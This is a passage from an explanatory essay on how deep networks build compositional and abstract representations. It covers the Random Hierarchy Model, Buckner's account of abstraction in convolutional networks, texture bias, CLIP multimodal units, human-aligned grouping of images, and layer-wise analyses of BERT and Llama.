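From this point on, a diagram of parts and wholes that treats each unit as one feature is misleading. Network Dissection, which names a unit after its best match, would probably label these units "dog", and a strong connection from one of them to a truck detector would look like evidence that the network uses dog features to detect trucks. If two connected units represent five features each, the connection between them could link any of 25 pairs of features. The car feature may still exist as a direction that combines many units, but researchers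 have to find that direction before they can trace what the network builds from it.

### What depth makes possible

A network with a single hidden layer can also approximate a chain of local functions, if the layer is large enough. Depth helps because later steps can reuse the results of earlier ones. For example, the tent function t rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Two units can compute it, since t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½). Applying t to its own output gives two peaks, and applying it ten times in all gives a zigzag with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces. A network with ten hidden layers needs only 20 units for this. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023, because each unit can add only one bend.

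Matus Telgarsky proved a more general theorem in 2016. For every k, there are functions that a network with about k³ small layers can compute, but that a network with about k layers cannot approximate unless its number of units grows exponentially with k. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, note that this result concerns only approximation and relies on extreme oscillations. The theorem gives no reason to think that recognising an owl involves such oscillations.

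Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Tomaso Poggio and others proved that deep networks need far fewer parameters than shallow ones to represent tree-shaped functions like the one above. But these results, too, show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or how many examples it would take.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

To study what networks learn, researchers need data whose true parts they know. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial task of this kind, the Random Hierarchy Model. It has n_c classes and L levels of rules. Each class has m rules, and each rule replaces the class with a string of s high-level features. Each of those features has m rules of its own, which replace it with s features from the level below, and so on down to the input. Every level has its own vocabulary of v features.

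To generate an example, one picks a class, applies one of its rules at random, and does the same for each resulting feature until all L levels are done. If the symbols had meanings, "owl" might become "head, wing" or "face, tail", and "head" might become "eye, beak" or "ear, beak". The network receives only the final string of sᴸ symbols and the class. Cagnetta and colleagues draw the rules at random, but no string can come from two different features. They call strings that come from the same feature synonyms, and swapping them never changes the class.

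When v = m = n_c = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, an input has 2³ = 8 symbols. Generating it takes one choice of rule at the top level, two at the next and four at the lowest, so each class has 8⁷ = 2,097,152 possible inputs, and the eight classes together have 8⁸ = 16,777,216. That is every possible string of eight symbols, because eight features with eight rules each use all 64 pairs. Only the labels therefore carry information about the rules, since every string can occur.

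Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on many versions of the task. They defined the sample size P* as the smallest number of training examples that brings the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing, and found

P* ≃ n_c mᴸ

In the case above, P* is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. This figure is rough because the formula describes how P* grows when m is large. A fourth level would raise the number of possible inputs to 8¹⁶, about 281 trillion, but P* only to 32,768. Deep networks without the convolutional structure needed about 2ᴸ times as many examples. In this case that is 8 times as many, which is still only 0.2% of the possible inputs.

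### Measuring insensitivity to synonyms

Low error doesn't show that a network solves the task through the hidden features. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore measured how much each layer's activations change when they exchange synonyms in the input. The sensitivity of layer k to synonyms at level l is

S(k, l) = average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖² / average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²

Here f_k(x) is the vector of activations in layer k, x′ is the input x with every level-l string replaced by a random synonym, y is an unrelated input, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences. If swapping synonyms changes the activations from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), the squared difference is 0.25. If the squared difference between the activations for unrelated inputs averages 5, the sensitivity is 0.25/5 = 0.05. A sensitivity of 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer's activations as much as replacing the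 entire input.

Across tasks of different sizes, the second layer's sensitivity to the lowest-level synonyms fell from high to low at about P* training examples. With v = m = n_c = 8, layers 2 and above became insensitive to level-1 synonyms, layers 3 and above to level-2 synonyms, and so on. The first layer generally can't become insensitive to synonyms because it only takes weighted sums of the input before its simple nonlinear step. If "aa" and "bb" are synonyms and "ab" and "ba" belong to another feature, no straight line separates the two groups, as in Lu and Yang's toy task.

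The order in which the layers discard information is better evidence for composition than insensitivity to synonyms at the output, which any network that classifies correctly must have. After layer 2, the network no longer distinguishes between pairs that stand for the same hidden feature, but it still distinguishes between different strings of hidden features. A network that mapped the raw input directly to the class would not need that stage. The test changes only the input, so it doesn't show how altering a hidden feature in layer 2 would affect layer 3.

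As the training set grew, sensitivity to synonyms fell at the same sample size for every level of the hierarchy. Although the layers formed a hierarchy, higher levels did not require more data than lower ones, which differs from the picture of a network that learns edges first and objects later.

### Finding synonyms by counting

The formula for P* has a simple explanation. Synonyms come from the same hidden feature, so within each class they are equally common at a given position in the input. Other strings usually differ in frequency, because random rules make some features more common in some classes. A learner can therefore find synonyms by counting how often each string occurs in each class, provided it has enough examples to tell real differences from chance.

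Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the relative size of the real differences as √(mv / mᴸ). With eight symbols per level and three levels, this is √(64/512), or about 35%. Among P training examples, an average of P / (n_c mv) = P/512 contain a particular pair at a particular position in a particular class. The relative size of the chance variation is one over the square root of that average.

| Training examples | Occurrences of a pair per class and position | Real differences | Chance variation |
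|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 35% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 35% | 35% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 35% | 12.5% |

The two are equal at 4,096 examples, and equating the general expressions gives n_c mᴸ again. Once a learner has identified the synonyms, it can replace each pair of symbols with one symbol, which shortens the input from eight symbols to four. Repeating this step gives two symbols and then the class.

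Gradient descent can count this way. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network that receives only the first pair of the input. After a single training step, the change in a hidden unit's response to a pair depends only on how often the pair occurred in each class. With enough data, synonyms have the same frequencies, so the unit responds to them the same way. This explains how one layer could learn one level, but not how all the layers of an ordinary network learn together.

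Ren and colleagues proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the whole hierarchy from about mᴸ examples, ignoring smaller factors. Their proof requires training the layers one at a time, starting nearest the input, with each layer predicting the class from the first string at its level. It assumes that the network's structure matches the tree and that class frequencies differ enough between strings with different meanings.

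After training, each layer represents a string approximately by the probability of each class given that string. For example, two synonyms might both receive a vector that begins 0.20, 0.05, 0.11. Inputs and labels generally don't contain enough information to recover the original rules, but these vectors are an adequate substitute because synonyms share them. Someone inspecting the network might therefore find no unit for a hidden feature, even though the network has learned to distinguish it from the others.

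### When networks fail to learn the hierarchy

Depth makes a large difference in the experiments. With s = L = 2, Cagnetta and colleagues found that two-layer networks learned only when trained on a significant fraction of all possible inputs, and that the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the total. If the same holds for three levels and eight symbols, a two-layer network would need a sizeable share of the 16.8 million inputs. No one has proved that shallow networks must fail in this way, and Ren and colleagues treat it as a conjecture.

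Deep networks also fail if training doesn't change their features. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their random starting values, and the network learns only how to combine the features it started with. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks whose structure matched the task. With few examples, the lazy networks did as well as normally trained ones, because they could use some of the same correlations between strings and classes. But they could not build the hierarchy, and they still made substantial errors even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs.

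In another experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules so that every string was equally common in every class, at every level. The task was still a chain of local functions that a deep network could represent compactly, but the frequency of strings no longer helped a learner tell the classes apart. Deep convolutional networks performed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when v exceeded 2. So a compositional task isn't necessarily learnable. The parts at each level also have to be informative about the answer, as wheels are if they appear more often in photographs of cars than of owls.

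### Relaxing the assumptions

The Random Hierarchy Model is more regular than real data. Each part has a fixed place, each string has one meaning, and the tree has the same shape for every input. In a photograph, an eye can be a little further from the beak without changing what the picture shows, and a dark circle might be a pupil or a wheel.

In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) allowed the positions of informative features to vary. In their Sparse Random Hierarchy Model, each informative feature comes with s₀ empty places and can occupy any position among them. Each empty place produces only empty places at the next level down. With s₀ = 1, the earlier task would have 64 positions, only eight of them informative, and small shifts of the informative symbols would leave the class unchanged.

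Convolutional networks needed about (s₀ + 1)² n_c mᴸ examples, up to a constant. For s₀ = 1, the factor (s₀ + 1)² is 4, regardless of the number of levels. For networks that learned separate weights for each position, this factor was (s₀ + 1)ᴸ, which grows with the number of levels. Tomasini and Wyart also found that networks became insensitive to small shifts and to synonyms at the same number of training examples. In this model, a network learns to tolerate shifts as part of learning the hierarchy.

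*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes both the fixed tree and the guarantee of a single meaning. In this version, a feature can produce two or three features at the level below, so inputs vary in length and don't mark where one part ends and the next begins. Three adjacent symbols might all come from one feature, or the first two might come from one feature and the third from another. English has similar ambiguities. In "the complex houses", for example, "houses" can be a noun or a verb.

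They constructed an algorithm that finds pairs and triples by their correlations with the class, subtracts the misleading contribution of pairs inside triples, and repeats this level by level. From the algorithm they predicted

P* ≃ (p₂²/2)¹⁻ᴸ · v · m₃ · m₂ᴸ⁻¹

where p₂ is the probability that a feature produces a pair, and m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part rules per feature. With p₂ = ½, each additional level multiplies the requirement by 8m₂. For three levels and a quarter of all possible pairs and triples in use, P* should grow as v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply it by 32. Convolutional networks followed this prediction, and in a less ambiguous setting transformers also followed the predicted growth. When many inputs fitted more than one class, the convolutional networks approached the lowest error that any classifier could reach.

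This is good evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on a known tree. The evidence that networks use the same algorithm is less direct, because it rests on the match in sample size. Parley and colleagues say it is unclear how convolutional networks keep track of which hidden features are next to each other. Their inputs also have the same number of levels on every branch, whereas clauses in real sentences can be nested to different depths.

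According to Parley and colleagues, earlier work found the same grouping of correlated strings in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. These models also recovered the hidden tree level by level. This extends the mechanism from classifying data to generating it, but the data again came from the fixed-tree model.

### Comparisons with real images

Cagnetta and colleagues compared their formula with results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, and calculated that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is a weak test because nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in the photographs. With four levels and 15 synonyms, the formula gives 506,250 examples, over eight times the number of images in the collection.

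Among common networks trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10, those whose output changes less when an image is slightly deformed also tend to make fewer errors. Both sensitivity to deformation and error rate fall as the training set grows. Tomasini and Wyart reproduced this pattern with artificial data from the sparse model, where it arises because the network learns the hierarchy and the tolerance of shifts together. The same mechanism may explain the pattern for photographs, but the correlation alone doesn't show that the networks recognise them through parts.

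Neural Low-Degree Filtering doesn't require a known tree, so researchers can apply it directly to photographs. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, derived it as a simplified version of gradient descent for early training, with very small initial weights and layers trained one at a time. In a two-class task, such as telling animals from vehicles, the label y is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. For each direction w in a layer's activations z, the procedure averages y(w·z)², where w·z is the activations' score on that direction. It keeps the directions where this average is furthest from zero.

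Suppose two animals score 2 and −2 on a direction, and two vehicles score 0.5 and −0.5. The average score is 0 for both classes, so a linear classifier can't use the average to tell them apart. But the average of y(w·z)² is (4 + 4 − 0.25 − 0.25) / 4 = 1.875, so the procedure keeps the direction. It then passes the selected scores through a random nonlinear layer to produce new combinations, and searches those in the same way. After the last layer, it fits a linear classifier.

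Dandi and colleagues conclude that depth helps when each intermediate feature, expressed in terms of the features already found, has a simple, detectable relationship to the label. In their artificial example, √d hidden variables are quadratic functions of d inputs, and the label depends on a quadratic function of the hidden variables. A method with fixed features must learn a fourth-degree function of the inputs, which takes on the order of d⁴ examples. The filtering procedure finds the hidden variables first and needs on the order of d²·⁵ examples. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million.

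On CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, the procedure made fewer errors than methods with random, unlearned features. It matched or outperformed gradient descent when there was little data or when gradient descent was still early in training. The first layer of its convolutional version selected a direction for colour and then several for edges and local contrast. One feature responded to edges in general at first, but only to more structured patterns in later layers. Dandi and colleagues also predicted how many examples it would take for each selected direction to stand out from noise, and the directions became stable at close to those numbers.

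So in real photographs, simple correlations with the label are enough to build some useful features in stages. It is less certain how closely ordinary training follows these stages. When Dandi and colleagues trained a network one layer at a time by gradient descent, each layer moved towards the procedure's directions while it was being trained. The distinct steps disappeared when they trained all layers together, as is usual. In the fully connected networks, a selected direction can also draw on every unit in the previous layer, so those experiments support the claim that networks build new features from old ones, but not the narrower claim that they build each whole from a small group of parts.

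## Abstraction as ignoring irrelevant differences

A network can build a feature from many earlier ones without making it abstract. An owl feature that combines wing, eye and beak features might still drop to zero whenever the owl turns its head. Abstraction concerns how a feature responds to changes in the input, so researchers can test for it without knowing how the network computes the feature.

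### Measuring abstraction

An abstract representation is invariant to changes that don't matter and selective for those that do. The ratio that Cagnetta and colleagues used for synonyms can measure both properties at once for any irrelevant edit, such as a change of pose or lighting. It is the average squared change in a layer's activations under the edit, divided by the average squared difference between the layer's activations for unrelated inputs.

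Suppose a layer's activations are (3, 1) for a photograph of an owl, (3, 1.4) for the same owl with its head turned, and (0, 1) for a teapot. Turning the owl's head moves the activations by a squared distance of 0.4² = 0.16, and replacing the owl with the teapot moves them by 3² = 9, so the ratio of the first to the second is about 0.02.

A layer needs more than invariance to get a low ratio. If its output is constant, its ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Shrinking a network's activations doesn't lower the ratio either, because dividing them all by 10 divides both the numerator and the denominator by 100.

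A low ratio doesn't guarantee that the layer distinguishes the right things. A unit that tracks the average brightness of a photograph has a low ratio, because its value barely changes when the owl turns its head and changes a lot between unrelated photographs. But it doesn't distinguish an owl from a teapot in the same light. A stricter test would replace the unrelated inputs with ones that differ only in what matters, such as the Samoyed and the white wolf in the same pose.

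This definition does not require later layers to be more abstract, and a transformer's residual stream can carry irrelevant details such as lighting into its last layers. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compared people's judgements of shapes with the activations at each layer of many networks. The final layer matched people's judgements best in every convolutional network tested, but the middle layers matched best in vision transformers trained on pairs of images and text. Agreement with people is only indirect evidence of abstraction, but this result is a reason not to assume that the last layer is the most abstract.

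A feature for a general category is not necessarily abstract in this sense either. For example, an "animal" feature that relies on the texture of fur may weaken when the animal stands in shadow.

### Buckner's argument about convolutional networks

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, argued that convolutional networks show how a mind could acquire abstract categories from experience. The problem goes back to John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must cover equilateral, right-angled and irregular triangles, although no triangle can be all of these at once. George Berkeley ridiculed the suggestion. He and David Hume held that people reason with particular triangles that stand for the rest, but this doesn't explain how the mind picks suitable examples.

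Buckner's solution runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyday categories are hard to recognise because their members vary in size, position, angle and other respects that don't affect membership. He calls this nuisance variation.
2. To cope with it, a system has to transform its representations until members of a category are closer to one another than to members of other categories.
3. Convolutional networks do this by alternating filters, which detect features, with pooling, which discards small differences in how a feature appears.
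4. They learn the transformations from examples, using mechanisms that are not specific to any category.
5. Convolutional networks therefore perform a kind of abstraction from experience, which he calls transformational abstraction.

Because the argument requires only closeness, it covers chairs as well as triangles. All triangles have three sides, but there may be no property that all chairs and only chairs have. Buckner borrows an image from neuroscience in which each category is a sheet of paper, and the sheets start out crumpled into one ball. Each layer of the network unfolds them a little, until a flat surface can pass between them. Different chairs remain at different points on their sheet, so the network doesn't have to make them identical.

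Max pooling passes on only the largest activation from a group of filters. Suppose three filters detect a line at slightly different positions, and their activations are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. After the line moves a little, they are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The next layer receives 0.9 in both cases. Repeating this over many layers lets the network tolerate larger changes. Buckner concludes that one format is more abstract than another, relative to a set of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the nuisance variation in those tasks.

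As evidence that networks succeed at this, Buckner points to a 2012 collection of photographs with 20 classes of object. Convolutional networks correctly labelled chairs, the hardest class, 50–70% of the time. This shows that the networks can handle a good deal of variation, but not that they do so in the way he describes.

One objection is that a shallow network can in principle approximate the same functions. Buckner accepts this but replies that it would need an impractical amount of computing resources. He cites a textbook calculation in which a convolutional network detects edges about 60,000 times more efficiently than a traditional network with three layers. That is a good reply if the aim is to explain why these networks succeed in practice.

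It is harder to say how much of the abstraction comes from experience. Buckner acknowledges that shared filters and pooling build in a strong assumption that a feature's exact position doesn't matter. He counts this as compatible with empiricism because the assumption applies to every category, but it means the network doesn't have to learn to tolerate changes in position. The training labels also help, because putting front and back views of a chair in the same class trains the network to treat the difference between them as irrelevant.

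A layer can tolerate nuisance variation and still carry information about it. Buckner says that later layers tolerate more of this variation, and he also cites a 2016 analysis by Hong and colleagues in which the deepest layers held the most accessible information about properties such as position and size. Suppose the activations are (10, 0.1) for an owl facing left, (10, −0.1) for the same owl facing right, and (−10, 0.1) for a teapot. The ratio of the squared distance between the two owl activations to that between the left-facing owl and the teapot is 0.2² / 20² = 0.0001, but a linear probe can still read which way the owl faces from the second number. Buckner uses this retained information to answer Hume's question about examples, since a network that retains pose information can also generate pictures of chairs in new poses.

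Adversarial examples are a more serious difficulty. Adding a little noise, almost invisible to people, can change a network's classification from correct to wrong, with high confidence in both cases. The noise is irrelevant to naming the object, so a network whose answer depends on it is not abstract in that respect. Buckner replies that he wants to explain broad patterns in how mammals categorise natural scenes, and that artificial images fall outside this aim. This reply may protect his comparison with the brain, but it limits his claim about abstraction to the variation found in natural images.

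Buckner makes a similar concession about physiology, because later researchers did not find the two distinct wiring patterns that Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for simple and complex cells. He claims only that networks and cortex share a generic mechanism, which alternates linear steps that detect features with nonlinear steps that tolerate variation.

He also leaves open whether a convolutional network could discover the most abstract properties on its own. The number of things in a set, for example, doesn't depend on their order, and it's unclear how filters and pooling would learn to ignore every possible reordering. His later book is more ambitious. According to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), it claims that suitable deep networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties.

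### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

Buckner's argument leaves open which differences a network will learn to ignore. People recognise a cat mainly by its shape, and if networks did the same, changing the texture of its fur should have little effect on how they classify it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another.

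They started with 160 photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories, on white backgrounds, and 48 images of textures, such as a patch of elephant skin. All four convolutional networks in the study classified all of these images correctly. The researchers then used style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the local patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories. The researchers gave them instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture and told them there was no right answer.

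Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Both people and networks often gave answers that matched neither, because many of the combined images were hard to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined networks that can use only small patches of an image, with no information about how the patches fit together. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels ranked the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore reach much of the usual accuracy on ImageNet without recognising shapes at all, and training on ImageNet puts little pressure on it to ignore texture.

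To change this, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. On these images, the network limited to small patches reached only 10.0% accuracy, even after training on them, while a ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. When shape and texture conflicted, the retrained ResNet-50 classified by shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. It was also more robust to almost every kind of distortion they tried, but less robust to blurring.

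The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same filters, pooling and number of layers, but they treat different things as irrelevant. This fits Buckner's definition, because texture is useful for classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs and becomes a nuisance only in the repainted ones. But it counts against the assumption that a convolutional network's design alone will lead it to the same abstractions as people. It also weakens the standard account, which Geirhos and colleagues call the shape hypothesis, that networks recognise objects by assembling edges into shapes.

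The experiment measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. A network that answers "elephant" may still represent the cat's shape, and its answer isn't entirely wrong, since the image does contain elephant skin. The scores come from networks published between 2012 and 2015, so they don't indicate the shape rates of current models. Researchers are still working on the problem in convolutional networks, as the title of *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) indicates.

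Newer models showed a similar weakness in a different test. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes three photographs, of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the vision models picked the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute this to the models' reliance on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

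### A unit for Spider-Man

A photograph of a person, a drawing of them and their written name share almost no shapes or textures. A feature that responds to all three has to ignore much larger differences than a change of pose. Neuroscientists found a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and the text "Halle Berry", but not to other names, according to OpenAI's summary of related work on artificial networks.

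*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) examined individual units in CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. One unit in its second-to-last layer responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". By contrast, a unit in the older network InceptionV1 responded to photographs of human faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

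The CLIP unit is therefore more abstract than the face unit with respect to the medium of the image. This may be because CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. A caption can mention Spider-Man whether the picture is a photograph or a cartoon, so the network benefits from treating the two alike. The captions play the same role as the class labels that group different views of a chair.

But the unit is less selective than the comparison with the Halle Berry neuron suggests. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the unit also responds to actual spiders and to spider-themed icons. It seems to represent a cluster of related things, and distinguishing the character from the animal would require other units as well. The examples also don't show how large the unit's average response to changes of medium is relative to its response to changes of subject. Measuring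 that ratio would require many matched images.

Ignoring the medium can also cause errors. Goh and colleagues showed that attaching a written label to an object can make CLIP misclassify it as the thing named on the label. The difference between a word and the thing it names matters for identifying what is in front of the camera, though not for finding pictures related to spiders.

### How people and networks group images

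The tests above measure whether a network treats two versions of the same thing alike. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) examines whether networks also group different things the way people do. Its levels of abstraction are levels of category generality, so the study concerns the is-a hierarchy as well as invariance.

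In one study, 473 people saw sets of three images and picked the odd one out. In class-boundary sets, two images came from one class and the third from another, such as two owls and a teapot. In fine-grained sets, all three came from the same class. In coarse-grained sets, each came from a different class, such as an owl, a duck and a truck, where most people would presumably pick the truck.

To get a network's answer, the researchers compared the activation vectors for each pair of images. They multiplied entries in the same position and added the results, so (2, 1) and (1, 1) have a similarity of 3. The image outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time.

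The table shows how often four of the vision transformers agreed with the majority of participants, before and after the researchers retrained the models. The bottom row shows how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others.

| Original training | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet classes (ViT-L) | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
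| Images without labels (DINOv2) | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| Matching images with text (SigLIP) | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| Writing captions (CapPa) | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| Agreement among people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

Before retraining, ViT-L was excellent at class boundaries but close to guessing on coarse-grained sets. It had learned to ignore differences between photographs of the same class, but not which classes people see as similar. A real network can therefore have abstraction without generality. Its training may be the reason, since training a network to name 1,000 classes does not directly reward it for placing owls closer to ducks than to trucks. A smaller network trained on the same task placed photographs of lizards close to those of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

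To retrain the networks, the researchers first adjusted the outputs of a large SigLIP model with a linear transformation, so that its answers more closely matched people's existing odd-one-out judgements on 1,854 objects. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the practical maximum was 66.7%. The adjusted model, called the teacher, then judged ten million new sets of three ImageNet photographs. Finally, the researchers trained the other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights. According to Lampinen and Greff, training directly on the human data would have failed because it contains too few images, and powerful models quickly overfit and forget earlier skills.

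The networks learned the teacher's degree of confidence as well as its choices. Suppose the teacher gives similarities of 2 for owl and duck, 1 for owl and truck, and 0 for duck and truck. Raising e to each number and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% that each pair belongs together. Training reduces the mismatch between these probabilities and the network's own.

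The networks' agreement with people improved most on the coarse-grained sets, where all four networks ended up above the level of agreement among people. The networks' answers count as correct when they match the majority, and a single person often differs from the majority on these sets, many of which have no obvious answer, so the higher agreement doesn't make the networks better judges than people.

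Only part of the improvement comes from human judgements. In a control experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the networks to copy the large SigLIP model without first adjusting it to match people. On coarse-grained sets, ViT-L still rose from 35.5% to 57.8%, about two thirds of its total gain. The same training lowered DINOv2 from 57.4% to 49.4%, so that network's improvement came entirely from the human data.

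After retraining, images from the same everyday category tended to move closer together, and images from very different categories, such as owls and trucks, moved further apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as evidence that a hierarchy can emerge in a system not explicitly trained on one, and the networks indeed never saw a tree of categories. But the researchers acknowledge that the teacher's judgements and the way they chose training images built in some of the structure. Each set of three training images had two from one of the teacher's clusters and one from another.

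The retrained networks were also better at other tasks. When a simple classifier had to learn each class from one labelled photograph, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. Accuracy also rose for every network when the classifier learned a category from some of its members and had to recognise others, such as learning "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then seeing poodles. On natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

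The results were less consistent when the object stayed the same but its appearance changed. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average for blurred or noisy photographs and by 1.4 points for sketches, sculptures and other renditions, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. Better grouping of categories therefore seems to help most when a network has to extend a category to new members, and less reliably when it has to ignore distortion or style.

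Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025 that handles text and images, by asking it in words which image was least similar to the others. It agreed with the majority on 61.3% of coarse-grained sets, less often than the retrained networks did but almost exactly as often as one person agrees with the rest. Because the test used the model's written answers rather than comparisons of its activation vectors, it shows that a model can group things much as people do, but not how the model arranges them internally.

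## Whether later layers of language models are more abstract

The usual expectation is that a language model's layers become more abstract with depth, going from word forms in the early layers to ideas in the late ones. The reasoning is that each layer can use the results of earlier ones, and abstract properties take more steps to compute than simple ones. For example, a network has to identify the words of a sentence before it can work out what the sentence claims. By this argument, the last layer should hold the most abstract content.

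The premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because they concern what a later layer could compute, which may differ from what training leads it to compute. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the last layer, a linear step turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. "Owl", "owls" and the French "hibou" mean nearly the same thing, but the model has to score them differently. Somewhere before the end, it must therefore bring back the differences of number, spelling and language that an abstract feature ignores. At most, the argument shows that abstract content comes after the simpler content it depends on, and the layers after that could do something else.

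### Grammar before meaning in BERT

Early evidence that later layers are more abstract came from BERT, a transformer that Google trained mainly to fill in hidden words in English text. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed it for eight kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether "she" and "the doctor" are the same person). They kept BERT's weights fixed and gave each probe only the vectors for the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

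They located each kind of information in two ways. In one, the probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights itself, and the researchers averaged the layer numbers using those weights. If a probe puts weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on layers 1, 2 and 3, the average is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.3. In the other, they trained a series of probes with access to more and more layers, starting from layer 0, which holds word vectors without any context. They then calculated

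expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

where Δ_ℓ is the gain in the probe's score from adding layer ℓ, for ℓ = 1 and above. Suppose the score is 80 at layer 0 and rises to 90, 94 and 96 as layers 1 to 3 become available. The gains are 10, 4 and 2, and the expected layer is (10 + 8 + 6) / 16 = 1.5.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures placed parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles and then coreference. The order was generally the same in the 12-layer version, with each kind of information at about the same relative depth.

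The measures pointed to different layers. For many tasks, the probes improved most over layers 1 to 7 but put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which let a probe guess many cases, so that it needs later layers only for the hard ones. If so, a task's expected layer depends partly on how many of its examples are easy, which complicates the ordering of tasks by layer. Layer 1 was enough to identify the type of many entities, such as places or organisations, although that task seems to depend on meaning. For some other semantic tasks, the weights were spread almost evenly over the whole network.

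The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled "toronto" as a place. After they identified its semantic role as the thing being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, in this case a sports team. So information from a supposedly later stage can change an earlier decision.

Adding BERT's last one or two layers to the probe's input sometimes lowered the scores, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to distracting features. Their cumulative method finds the layer at which information becomes available but doesn't test whether later layers still carry it. The order they found is therefore compatible with BERT's most abstract content being some way before the output. As with other probes, the results don't establish that BERT uses the information the probes read.

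### What happens when a layer is skipped

A more direct way to test what later layers do is to remove them. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Most of their main results come from running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ten arithmetic word problems.

One study first measured how much each layer changes the residual stream. If the stream has length 5 and a layer adds a vector of length 1, the layer's relative contribution is 0.2. Contributions were fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected, because the stream grows as layers add to it, and weight decay, a common training technique, discourages later layers from growing their weights to match.

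The direction of the layers' contributions also changed at the middle. Layers in most of the first half tended to subtract from what the residual stream already contained, while later layers tended to reinforce it.

To find out which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with one layer skipped, so that the next layer received the stream unchanged. They compared what every later layer added in the two runs:

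relative change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

Here c is a later layer's normal contribution, c′ is its contribution after the skip, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) after the skip, the relative change is 1/5 = 0.2. They took the largest change over all positions and prompts, in case a deep computation needed some layers only rarely.

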